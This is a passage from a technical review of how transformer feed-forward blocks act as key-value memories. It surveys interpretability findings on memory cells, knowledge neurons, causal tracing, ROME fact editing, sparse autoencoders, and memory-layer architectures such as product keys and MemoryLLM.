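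That comparison makes the result look stronger than it is. The chance figure assumes that all 267,744 words are equally likely to come next, but about one word in twenty in English is "the", so always guessing "the" might have matched about as often as the values did. The study lacks a fairer baseline, which would pair each value with the next word of some other cell's prefix.

The strongest cells are harder to explain by common words. Geva's team picked the 100 values that put the most probability on a single word, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of them, at least one of the key's top 50 prefixes continued with that word. A value in layer 15 favoured "part", which followed 92% of its key's top prefixes, as in "owing in large part". Another value favoured "line", which followed 84%, as in "ship of the line". Cells that seem to fit the memory view this well are exceptions. Another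 of the values favoured "jail", which followed only two of its key's top 50 prefixes.

Requiring the exact next word is a strict test, since a value could favour the right kind of word without ranking the exact word first. In 2022, Geva and colleagues therefore checked whether each value's top 30 words had something in common. They sampled 160 values from the Wikipedia model and 120 from the 12-layer GPT-2, and graduate students looked for concepts shared by at least four of the words. One GPT-2 value favoured food and drink words, such as "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "burgers", and another favoured "which", "whose", "whom" and similar words. This time the study included a baseline of random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real values.

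| Source of the top 30 words | Fit a concept, Wikipedia model | Fit a concept, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a single cell | 55.1% | 36.7% |
| Random vector | 22.7% | 16% |
| Output of a whole block | 19.7% | 11.8% |

The first and last rows leave out concepts made up only of function words or punctuation. The advantage over random vectors is clear and may be larger than measured. In the Wikipedia model, whose vocabulary contains many names, none of the concepts in the random vectors were semantic or syntactic. The students also found the task hard, taking 8.5 minutes per value, and may have missed concepts that require specialist knowledge to recognize.

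Vocabulary projection assumes that all layers write in the same space as the output matrix, which Geva's team called naive in 2020. If early layers use a different space, that would explain why their values failed to predict the next word. But in the 2022 study, the students found concepts in every layer, including the lowest, so early values are at least partly readable as words. These values may be more useful to later layers than for predicting the next word.

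Newer models show a similar difference between layers. In OLMo 2 7B, Avrahamy and colleagues tracked how sharply the weights of cells favour a few words over the rest. This preference grew early in training and was strongest in the middle and final layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, they worked mostly on layers 18 and 22 of 32, where the residual stream lines up best with the output matrix. Gemma 2 2B uses the same matrix for embeddings and output, so the projection is reasonable for early layers too. In other models, a value in an early layer that gives a meaningless list of words may well have a function that the projection cannot show.

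### Promoting words and suppressing them

Interpreting a value by its top words alone assumes that cells mostly work by raising words' scores. In 2020, Geva and colleagues had guessed that blocks might instead lower the leading candidate's score. Their 2022 study tested this on the ten cells in each layer with the largest contributions. In a 24-layer GPT-2, when a word took first place and kept it to the end, the cell that favoured it most added 8.5 to its logit on average. When a word lost first place, the cell that favoured it most still added 4.0, and the ten cells averaged close to zero. These words mostly lost first place because other words' logits rose past theirs. In the last few layers, however, a small group of cells strongly lowered the leading word's logit.

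Suppression is easier to find at the bottom of a value's projection onto the vocabulary, because a list of the top words doesn't show it. In the 66-billion-parameter OPT model, Voita and colleagues found 5,351 cells that respond to only a few tokens, usually forms of one word. One responds to "weather", and its value promotes "patterns" and "conditions", which often come next, but suppresses "weather" itself. More than 80% of these cells have values that suppress the tokens that trigger them.

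If the projection describes what a value does, raising a cell's coefficient should make the model more likely to produce that value's top words. Geva and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 with prompts that tend to produce toxic text. They picked ten values by hand with top words like "safe" and "thank" and fixed their coefficients at 3. Toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, rose from 21.7 to 25.3. Ten values picked by an automatic toxicity score lowered the rate only to 52.7%. The projection was therefore a useful guide to at least some cells, although forcing a coefficient to a high value does not show what the cell normally does.

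### Many cells at once

A block adds up hundreds of active cells, so its output can differ from that of every individual cell. Geva and colleagues measured how often this happens on 4,000 prefixes that their model had not trained on. In every layer, the block's top word differed from every cell's top word in at least 68% of cases. When at least one cell agreed with the block, the word was a common one such as "the" or "of" in 60% of cases, and the prefix had fewer than five tokens in 43%. They suggest that individual cells may store very common continuations, while other predictions need a combination of cells.

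The model then adds the block's output to the residual stream, which already has a top word. Usually that word stayed on top, even though the block's own top word was different. When the top word did change, it rarely changed to the block's top word. More often it changed to a third word that had been on top in neither. Of 100 such changes at the last layer, 34 were to a related word, such as from "later" to "earlier", and 66 were to a word with a quite different meaning.

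A newer measurement suggests that the combination of cells matters in current models too. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, kept only the ten most active cells at each position in a middle layer and set the rest to zero. Those ten accounted for 16% of the variance in the block's output in Gemma 2 2B and 24% in Llama 3.1 8B. Correctly labeling a handful of strongly active cells therefore still leaves most of the output unexplained.

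### Original cells and learned features

Because single cells mix several patterns, many researchers train a second network to find units that mix fewer. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a block's output from a few active features out of many thousands. A transcoder predicts the block's output from its input, also through a few active features, so it can replace the block when researchers trace how a model reaches a prediction. Both are built like a feed-forward block, with an input vector and an output vector for each feature, but researchers train them to keep few features active at once.

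Ye and colleagues asked whether these features are really easier to interpret than the original cells. They applied the same tests to all of them and also to a model with random weights. For layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, the results were:

| Measure | Original cells | Only the ten most active cells | Sparse autoencoder | Transcoder | Random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.679 |
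| Accuracy of probes | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.798 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.007 |
| Removal of a misleading cue | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.004 |
| Variance of output explained | 1.000 | 0.160 | 0.699 | 0.637 | 1.000 |
| Interpretable to a person, out of 50 | 14 | 18 | 15 | 27 | not tested |

For the first measure, a language model describes a feature, then uses the description to guess which of 14 new texts activate the feature. The sparse autoencoder scores higher than the original cells, but most of the difference disappears when only the ten most active cells count. In Llama 3.1 8B, the original cells score 0.751, the ten most active score 0.807 and the autoencoder scores 0.817. Part of the autoencoder's advantage may therefore come from having few features active at a time, which makes activity easier to describe.

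The absolute scores mean little. Only two of the 14 texts activate the feature, so a judge that always answered "inactive" would be right 86% of the time, more often than any method in the table. The random model also scores close to the original cells, and Ye's team reports error ranges of about 0.25 in either direction, which are larger than all of these differences.

Probes are small classifiers used to recognize a property of the text, such as its sentiment, from a few features. Here too the random model does nearly as well. Absorption measures how far a simple concept, such as "starts with S", gets split across several features, and the original cells do best. Autoencoders do better at removing a misleading cue from a classifier, such as a person's gender when the task is to recognize their profession, but Ye's team found that score unstable. The team also tried to change one fact about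 an entity, such as a country's capital, by editing its features. This worked in at most about 1% of cases, whichever features they used.

For the last row of the table, one of the researchers looked at the ten texts that most activated each feature, without knowing where the feature came from. The researcher could interpret only 14 of the 50 original cells, about the same as for the autoencoder. They could interpret 27 of the transcoder features, but 16 of those responded to surface patterns such as a particular word or punctuation mark.

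This is far fewer than in 2020, when students found a pattern for every key. The two studies used different models and different standards. The students needed three similar prefixes out of 25, while Ye's annotator looked for a clear pattern across ten texts. By the stricter standard, most cells in this layer have no obvious meaning, at least to one person reading short lists. The same annotators would have to apply the same rules to both models to determine how much of the drop is due to the models.

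The original cells and the transcoder features were also mostly different. Ye's team compared the output vectors of the 9,216 cells with those of the 16,384 transcoder features using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Only 527 pairs scored above 0.9. For 41% of the cells and 66% of the transcoder features, the closest match scored below 0.3. The annotator could interpret 23 of 50 cells that had a close match but only 9 of 50 that had none.

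The transcoder may break mixed cells down into simpler parts, or it may produce features that the block does not use. Other researchers have raised the second concern after finding interpretable features in autoencoders trained on random models. Ye's comparison cannot distinguish these possibilities because it matches each feature with a single cell. A feature that the block represents through a combination of twenty cells could have low similarity to each of them and still be part of what the block computes.

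## What happens when feed-forward memories are changed

A cell's top texts and the projection of its value onto the vocabulary can suggest what the cell does, but not whether the model relies on it. To test that, researchers change something inside the model and measure the effect on the output. They have mostly done this with facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in. Their experiments bear on three claims that are easy to confuse: that feed-forward blocks matter for recalling facts, that each fact sits in a few memory cells, and that editing a cell can change one fact and nothing else. The first could be true without the second, because a model could need its feed-forward blocks for every fact it recalls and still spread each fact over thousands of cells.

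### Patching one prompt

Activation patching replaces an internal activation with its value from another run. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a version called causal tracing, which takes three runs. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give probabilities for the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

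1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt and the researchers save every activation. The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but overwrite one activation with its saved value, such as the output of one feed-forward block at the last token of "Needle". The later layers then compute as usual.

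The effect of that activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. If the restored run gave 0.301, the effect would be 0.3, about a third of the probability lost to the noise. Repeating the restored run for every layer and position produces a map of where restoring helps. Researchers often restore five or ten neighbouring layers together, which makes the map less precise.

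A large effect means the activation carries enough information to restore the answer. However, noisy embeddings are unlike any the model was trained on. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe a version that uses a second prompt instead of noise. We save an activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in", insert it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in", and check whether the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

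### A few cells per fact

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the cells behind individual facts in a 12-layer BERT with 3,072 cells per layer. They gave the model prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and scored each cell with integrated gradients, using a coefficient of zero as the baseline. Because only one cell changes at a time, completeness makes its score equal to the drop in the correct answer's probability if that cell alone were switched off. They approximated the average slope with 20 steps. For each prompt, they kept the cells with at least a fifth of the highest score. They then kept only those that recurred across most of the differently worded prompts for the same fact, and adjusted the cutoff until two to five cells per fact remained on average.

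This left 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact, mostly in the top layers. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 of them on average, while facts about different relations shared almost none. Setting the coefficients of a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. When Dai's team chose the most active neurons instead, both changes were below 2%.

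The drop partly reflects how the neurons were chosen, since the score used to choose them already measures what happens when each one is switched off. A more independent test used text from the web. The neurons had an average coefficient of 0.485 on texts that mentioned both the subject and the answer (with the answer masked), compared with 0.019 on texts chosen only for mentioning the subject.

Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by subtracting the old answer's embedding from the values of about four neurons and adding eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer became the top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. A few neurons can evidently influence a fact, but most attempts to replace one failed. To erase a whole relation, the researchers set the values of 20 neurons to zero. Doing this for places of birth roughly doubled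 perplexity on that relation and raised it by 1.1% on others. Doing it for citizenship raised perplexity on citizenship by only 37%.

### Tracing facts to blocks

Meng and colleagues applied causal tracing to 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

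They then restored the stream in a low layer while holding the feed-forward outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Restoring the stream no longer had its effect, so its information must reach the prediction through later feed-forward blocks. Fixing the feed-forward outputs in this way made little difference when the restored layer was higher, and fixing the attention outputs produced no comparable pattern.

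This is fairly direct evidence that the feed-forward blocks matter for recall. It led Meng and colleagues to propose that the middle blocks detect the subject and add its properties to the stream, and that attention later copies the relevant information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle blocks could store any fact.

### A feed-forward matrix as a linear store

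To test this idea, Meng and colleagues tried to write new facts into a single block with a method called ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing. ROME doesn't work on single cells. It treats the full list of memory coefficients, m, as an address, and the matrix of values, V, as a store that returns the output mV. (Meng's team calls the address a key, but it is not a key in the sense of one cell's input weights.)

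Suppose the Space Needle produces the address m\*, and we have found an output v\* that would make the model answer "Paris". ROME looks for a new matrix V′ that returns v\* exactly for m\*, while changing the outputs for other addresses as little as possible in terms of squared error. The solution is

V′ = V + C⁻¹m\*ᵀ(v\* − m\*V) / (m\*C⁻¹m\*ᵀ)

where C records how strongly each pair of cells is active together on Wikipedia text. For any other address m, the output changes by

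(mC⁻¹m\*ᵀ) / (m\*C⁻¹m\*ᵀ) × (v\* − m\*V)

The fraction is 1 for m\* itself and close to 0 for addresses that have little in common with it.

In a small example without C, two cells have the values (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the address m\* is (1, 2). The block returns (2, 2), but we want (2, 7). To supply the missing (0, 5), ROME adds (0, 1) to the first value and (0, 2) to the second, in proportion to the cells' coefficients. The values become (2, 1) and (0, 3), and the output is now 1 × (2, 1) + 2 × (0, 3) = (2, 7). But an input that activates only the first cell, with a coefficient of 1, now gets (2, 1) instead of (2, 0). Including C reduces such side effects on common addresses.

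To get m\*, ROME averages the coefficients at the subject's last token over 50 short random texts that end with the subject. It then uses gradient descent to find v\*, a block output that makes the new answer likely without changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is a". It changes the weights only after computing both.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements they had written for this purpose. The results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of them, in percent of cases, were:

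| Method | New answer more likely than old | Same, on paraphrases | Old answer still more likely for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |

After ROME inserted the claim that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, but it still described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy and astrophysics. The knowledge-neuron method had almost no effect. Dai's team had designed it for BERT, which may explain some of the difference.

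ROME's success shows that a feed-forward matrix can be edited to store a new association that carries over to other wordings. It doesn't show that the old fact was stored in that matrix, because gradient descent picks v\* for its effect on the answer, without locating the old fact. It also doesn't support the claim that a fact is stored in a few cells, since the edit changes the values of many cells at once. The evidence on location is that edits carried over best at the subject's last token and in middle layers, with a peak at layer 18, close to where tracing had found the largest effects.

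### Recall in stages

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how models retrieve facts stored in their weights to answer a prompt. They used about 1,200 prompts for each of two models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion parameters). In "Beats Music is owned by", for example, the model has to combine the subject, "Beats Music", with the relation, "is owned by", to predict "Apple".

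The first experiment prevented the last position from attending to other parts of the prompt, in several neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. So information about the relation seems to reach the last position before information about the subject.

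Next, they projected the stream at the subject's last token onto the vocabulary and took the top 50 words. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". They measured the share of the 50 that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, compared with 4% for the average of the subject's embeddings in GPT-2. Setting the outputs of ten consecutive early feed-forward blocks to zero at this position reduced the share by about 88%. Doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%.

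The answer itself mostly came from attention. In 68.2% of GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention block added to the last position a vector whose top word was the answer. A feed-forward block did so in 31.3%. Before attention extracted it, the answer had an average rank of about 1,000 in the subject's vector, so attention did more than copy the top word. In 30.2% of the extractions, at least one attention head encoded the link from subject to answer in its weights.

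This account gives early feed-forward blocks a large role but splits the storage of facts between them and attention. Its weakness is that words in a Wikipedia paragraph about Iron Man are related to him but need not be facts about him. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found in *Summing Up The Facts* that recall involves several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up to favour the right answer, which makes a single lookup even less likely.

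### Where tracing points and where edits work

If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing should work best there. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect of the feed-forward blocks at several layers, edited the fact with ROME at each of those layers, and recorded how much the edit raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

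At layer 6, where researchers usually edit GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts with larger tracing effects (correlation −0.13). In most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Edits to the usual layers worked even though many facts seemed to be stored elsewhere.

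ROME's success rate was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. But Hase's team got the same result with scores for paraphrases and similar subjects, with GPT-2 XL, and with other editing methods. They also tried other editing tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance. It explained the most when the editing task copied the tracing setup, where the model had to give the correct answer despite noise added to the subject.

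Hase and colleagues argued that tracing still shows where a fact is present as the model processes a prompt, whereas editing depends on where a change can override what the other layers contribute. They suggested that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. *Factual Association*, course notes from the lab of David Bau, one of ROME's creators, presents the critique as showing that recall involves many parameters and layers.

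Makelov and colleagues explain how an edit can work in a block that does not hold the fact. GPT-2 small has 3,072 cells per layer but a stream of width 768, so at least 2,304 independent directions in the list of coefficients have no effect on the block's output. Let u be a unit vector in one of these directions, and suppose the coefficients' component along u differs by 4 between the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts. Let w be a unit vector at right angles to u, along which the component is the same for both prompts but would change the answer if it were altered. Patching along the unit vector (u + w)/√2 moves the coefficients by 2u + 2w. Only the 2w part affects the block's output, so the patch can change the answer even though neither u nor w normally plays a part in choosing between the two cities.

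They found this pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching one learned direction often changed the answer, but the effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that cannot reach the output. Patching all of the block's coefficients did almost nothing. They also showed that a ROME edit is roughly equivalent to intervening along one direction, so an edit could work in most blocks between the subject and the answer, whether or not those blocks store the fact.

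Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, reached a similar conclusion by editing internal activations. They searched for the best edit at each location and found that edits at random locations could work as well as retraining the whole model. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where a model stores anything. Evidence that feed-forward blocks act as memories has to come from experiments that disable or restore them.

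### Knowledge or patterns of expression

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied Dai's method to grammar instead of facts. In BERT, they found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural words "these" and "those". The method identified the plural neuron for every plural determiner-noun pair they tested. The grammar neurons were as concentrated as those for facts and lay in the same top layers.

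Switching off the plural cell made words like "both" and "several" less likely. It also made "scattered" less likely, a word that can go with a singular noun but more often goes with a plural one. This suggests that the cell reflects how often words occur together rather than a rule of grammar. Switching off cells rarely changed whether the model chose the right word. Even in the most affected test, accuracy fell only from 100% to 94.8%.

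Niu's team also tested whether ROME edits have the same consequences as a real change of belief. After an edit that moved Canada's capital from Ottawa to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache and a dentist for tooth pain. The team concludes that the feed-forward blocks store "token expression patterns", not knowledge.

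Part of this dispute is about the word "knowledge". Meng and colleagues had already said that ROME changes a fact in one direction only, which is how a memory that goes from a subject to its properties would behave. Niu and colleagues accept that the blocks store patterns people can interpret, but their results count against the idea that a few cells hold a fact in a form the whole model uses. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports that edited models also fail simple tests with negated sentences. It suggests that edits create shortcuts to the new answer that bypass the meaning of the sentence, and that standard tests miss this because they contain no negated cases.

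A newer replication casts doubt on whether knowledge neurons are specific to facts. *Darkness Visible* (2026) applied Dai's scoring to 20 prompts in one layer of a language model. On average, 7.3 of the 20 highest-scoring cells for each prompt came from the same group of 27 cells, compared with 0.2 expected by chance. Setting the top 20 to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points. The proposed explanation is that these cells push the output towards function words such as "the" and so control whether a fact is expressed, while attention supplies the fact itself.

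That rise is odd, because a positive score in Dai's method means switching off the cell alone lowers the probability. Either the cells interact strongly or the ranking included negative scores. The replication is also small, and it compares cells for single prompts, whereas Dai's team kept only cells shared across several wordings of a fact.

Other researchers still find the method useful. Wang, Chen and colleagues, in *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons*, used it to track how models recall facts at each step of a reasoning problem. Models often failed to recall a fact they needed and took a shortcut instead. Strengthening recall improved their reasoning. So the method can find places where an intervention helps, even if the fact is not stored there.

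### A lookup without simple steps

In 2023, interpretability researchers tried to work out exactly how feed-forward blocks look up a fact. They studied a narrow case, how the language model Pythia 2.8B recalls which of three sports each of 1,500 athletes plays. Early attention combines the parts of a name at its last token. Five feed-forward blocks then turn the combined name into a vector from which a linear classifier can read the sport. A version of the model reduced to these components gave the right sport for 86% of the athletes in a filtered set.

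The lookup was spread across multiple cells and more than one layer. The cells that contributed most to the sport received inputs that already depended on the combination of first and last name, so earlier cells must have done part of the lookup. In a one-step lookup, a single cell would recognize "Michael" together with "Jordan" and add "basketball". A classifier's accuracy on names it had not seen also improved steadily from block to block. If the lower blocks gave each name its own arbitrary code and the upper blocks looked up the codes, the classifier should have done no better than chance on those names until the lookup began.

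After more than six months of combined work, the researchers largely gave up on explaining the mechanism. They argued that this kind of memorization may have no simple steps. Knowing that Tim Duncan played basketball doesn't help predict George Brett's sport, so there is no general rule to learn, and little in training favors an arrangement people can read. They recommended treating the early blocks as a lookup table and studying what later layers do with its output. One task in one model cannot prove that no simpler description exists, but this finding is consistent with the constructions in which random keys and mixed values store many facts.

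Failing to find a fact in individual cells doesn't contradict the view that feed-forward blocks store facts. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) describe most earlier work as forensic, because it searches trained models for facts. They instead generate a block's weights directly from a table of facts. They still regard the probing and editing experiments as strong evidence that feed-forward blocks store facts, though the work of Hase's and Makelov's teams has weakened the argument from editing.

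### Newer models

Most of these experiments used GPT-2, GPT-J or BERT. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated causal tracing on 17 models. Restoring early feed-forward outputs had a large effect in the GPT and most LLaMA models, but in Qwen models early attention mattered a lot too. They then severed the layers where effects were most concentrated and measured how much of the tracing effect disappeared:

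| Model | Attention severed | Feed-forward severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this measure, the feed-forward blocks are essential in all four models. Choe and colleagues do not trust it for attention, because information can take another route around a severed layer. When they set the outputs of five consecutive early attention layers in Qwen to zero, the model also produced many fewer words related to the subject. They conclude that Qwen models store many facts in early attention. But early attention also combines the parts of a name, as it does in Pythia. Without it, the feed-forward blocks might lack the information needed to identify the subject.

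Studies from 2026 mostly agree that feed-forward blocks matter for recall, but they place it in different layers. *Moir* (2026) reports a peak at layer 4 in Llama 3.1 8B and a much broader spread in OLMo 2. In Qwen3, instruction tuning moved the peak from layer 8 to layer 14. In Gemma 2 2B, *Circuit-Diff* (2026) found the largest gap between the effects of severing feed-forward blocks and severing attention in layers 3 to 10. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared ordinary language models with diffusion models, which fill in masked words in any order. Both kinds depended on early and middle feed-forward blocks at the subject's last token, though recall was more spread out in the diffusion models. Disabling the blocks confirmed this dependence.

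The location also depends on what the model recalls. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced rules in three forms: a formula, a description in words and a worked instance. In Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and LLaMA 3, the traced effects peaked in earlier layers for formulas and descriptions than for instances. An edit in one place could therefore change how a model states a rule without changing how it applies the rule.

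Editing methods have also moved away from changing a single location. MEMIT, ROME's successor, spreads each change over several layers and can insert up to 10,000 facts, according to *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023). *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) describes facts as distributed but partly localizable, and notes that MEMIT has no explicit constraint to protect the model's existing correct knowledge. *Moir* says that the weights important for facts also serve unrelated abilities such as coding and mathematics. Choosing the right layer does not by itself protect those abilities, so *Moir* constrains the direction of its edits.

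## Models built with explicit memories

If feed-forward blocks are lookup tables, researchers should be able to replace them with real tables and lose little performance. Sukhbaatar's team did this on a small scale with persistent vectors. Later experiments are larger and differ in how they look up entries. Some compare learned keys with the whole vector at a position, which includes context. Others use only the current token or the last few tokens. The output of a token-based table can't depend on anything else in the text, so the performance lost by switching to one roughly indicates how much ordinary blocks do beyond token lookup.

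### Large tables addressed by context

In *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys*, Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019) replaced the feed-forward block in one to three layers of a transformer with a much larger memory. A small network turns the block's input into a query, usually of 512 numbers. The memory picks the k keys that best match the query, applies softmax to their match scores, and returns the weighted sum of the corresponding values.

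With a million keys, comparing the query with each of them would be very slow. Lample's team instead built every key by joining two half-length sub-keys, taken from two lists of 1,024. This gives 1,024 × 1,024 combinations, each with its own value, and a much quicker search:

1. Split the query in half and compare each half with its own list.
2. Keep the k best sub-keys from each list.
3. Add up the scores for all k × k combinations and keep the k best.

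Suppose k is 2, the scores in one list are 6, 3 and 1, and those in the other are 4, 2 and 0. The search keeps 6 and 3 from the first list and 4 and 2 from the second. The four possible sums are 10, 8, 7 and 5, so it returns the keys that score 10 and 8. It can't miss a better key, because any key that uses the sub-key scoring 1 scores lower than the two keys that have the sub-key scoring 6 or 3 in its place.

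For K keys and queries of width d, the number of operations falls from K × d to about (√K + k²) × d. With a million keys and k = 32, that is about 2,000 comparisons instead of a million.

On English news text, a 12-layer model with one such memory reached a perplexity of 15.6, compared with 17.7 without the memory and 16.0 for an ordinary model with 24 layers. It was also almost twice as fast as the 24-layer model. In a 6-layer model, a memory with about 16,000 values only matched the feed-forward block it replaced, while one with a million lowered perplexity from 23.0 to 18.0.

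In a six-layer model, the memory helped least in layer 1 and most in layers 4 and 5. Lample and colleagues suspected that the query has to be more abstract than the input tokens, and that later layers have to process what the memory returns. If so, the lookup depends on earlier layers, including their feed-forward blocks, to compute a useful query.

*Memory Layers at Scale* (Berges, Oğuz and colleagues, 2024) extended the design to 128 billion memory parameters and added a gate to the output. The base model, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 32.6 on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions. Adding a memory with one million values raised the score to 42.9, and 64 million values raised it to 62.1, close to the 64.0 of Llama 2 7B, which took ten times the computation to train. The gain on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, was much smaller, from 72.7 to 77.3.

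Berges and colleagues replaced only a few feed-forward blocks with memory layers. The training loss was 2.11 with one memory layer, 2.06 with three well-spaced ones and 2.11 with six. They concluded that a model needs both kinds of layer. However, all the memory layers share one table, so each additional one removes a feed-forward block without adding any values. Part of the increase in loss from three to six may reflect the smaller number of parameters.

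### Blocks that receive only the current token

The 2026 paper *MemoryLLM*, by Jaiswal and colleagues at Apple, describes a model of the same name that takes context away from every feed-forward block. Each block receives the embedding of the current token, X₀, instead of the residual stream, so the formula for a layer becomes

X_next = X + Attention(X) + FeedForward(Norm(X₀))

Each layer has its own learned normalization weights. The blocks are otherwise ordinary gated ones, with keys and values. But a block now returns the same vector for "press" in every sentence, so after training, a table of its outputs for every token in the vocabulary can replace it. For the largest model, with 24 layers, a width of 2,048 and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the tables take up 12.6 GB.

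The team trained models with about 250 million, 750 million and 1 billion parameters. After 50 billion tokens of training, perplexities were as follows (active parameters exclude the blocks that tables can replace):

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Perplexity on C4 | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 737M | 737M | 19.7 | 25.5 |
| MemoryLLM | 1,208M | 402M | 20.9 | 27.3 |
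| MemoryLLM | 737M | 245M | 22.1 | 30.0 |
| Ordinary | 265M | 265M | 23.2 | 32.2 |

At the same total size, removing context raised perplexity by 12% on C4, a collection of web text, and by 18% on WikiText-2. Even the MemoryLLM model with 1.2 billion parameters did worse than the ordinary one with 737 million. The blocks in an ordinary model must therefore do something useful that a token table cannot. But the smaller MemoryLLM model beat an ordinary model with slightly more active parameters, so the tables contribute a good deal. To work out what share of a block's work is token lookup, we would also need the perplexity of a model trained without feed-forward blocks.

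For the 1-billion-parameter models, *MemoryLLM* also reports a notable gap, which narrowed as training went from 25 billion to 150 billion tokens.

The blocks have only one possible input per vocabulary token, so the team could compute every memory coefficient for every token. Tokens with similar coefficients formed recognizable groups, such as personal names, places and punctuation marks. This is weaker evidence of an organized memory than it might seem, because similar tokens tend to have similar embeddings, and similar inputs usually produce similar coefficients.

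The team also scaled down the blocks' output in the trained 1-billion-parameter model. Halving it cut accuracy from 51.6% to 31.7% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and from 36.1% to 10.9% on LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage. Accuracy fell less on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text (37.2% to 33.0%), and on PIQA (70.2% to 68.0%). *MemoryLLM* concludes that the blocks matter more for recall than for reasoning.

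The split between the two kinds of task is debatable. LAMBADA counts as recall, although its passages were chosen so that people need the whole passage to guess the last word. Scores on two of the four reasoning tests also had little room to fall. The full model scored 52.3% on WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50%, and 62.1% on BoolQ, where always answering "yes" gives about the same.

### Giving some of the context back

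Flex-MemoryLLM, from the same paper, divides each feed-forward block into two parts. The first takes the residual stream as its input, as usual, and the second takes only the token embedding. An ordinary feed-forward block in these models has about 8h² parameters, where h is the width of the residual stream. In the versions tested, the first part has h², 2h² or 3h² parameters and the second has the rest.

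With 3h², the model used 704 million active parameters. Its perplexity was close to that of the ordinary 1.2-billion-parameter model and better than that of an ordinary model with 737 million. So about five-eighths of the feed-forward parameters can work without context with little increase in perplexity, provided that the other three-eighths receive it. This is the paper's best evidence that much of what these blocks do could be token lookup, and it also shows that the rest is important.

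### Tables for short phrases

A table indexed by single tokens has the same entry for "Wales" in "Princess of Wales" and in "South Wales". *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduces Engram, a module that looks up entries by the last two and the last three tokens instead. Engram uses parameters that would otherwise go to the experts of a mixture-of-experts model, and does not replace whole feed-forward blocks.

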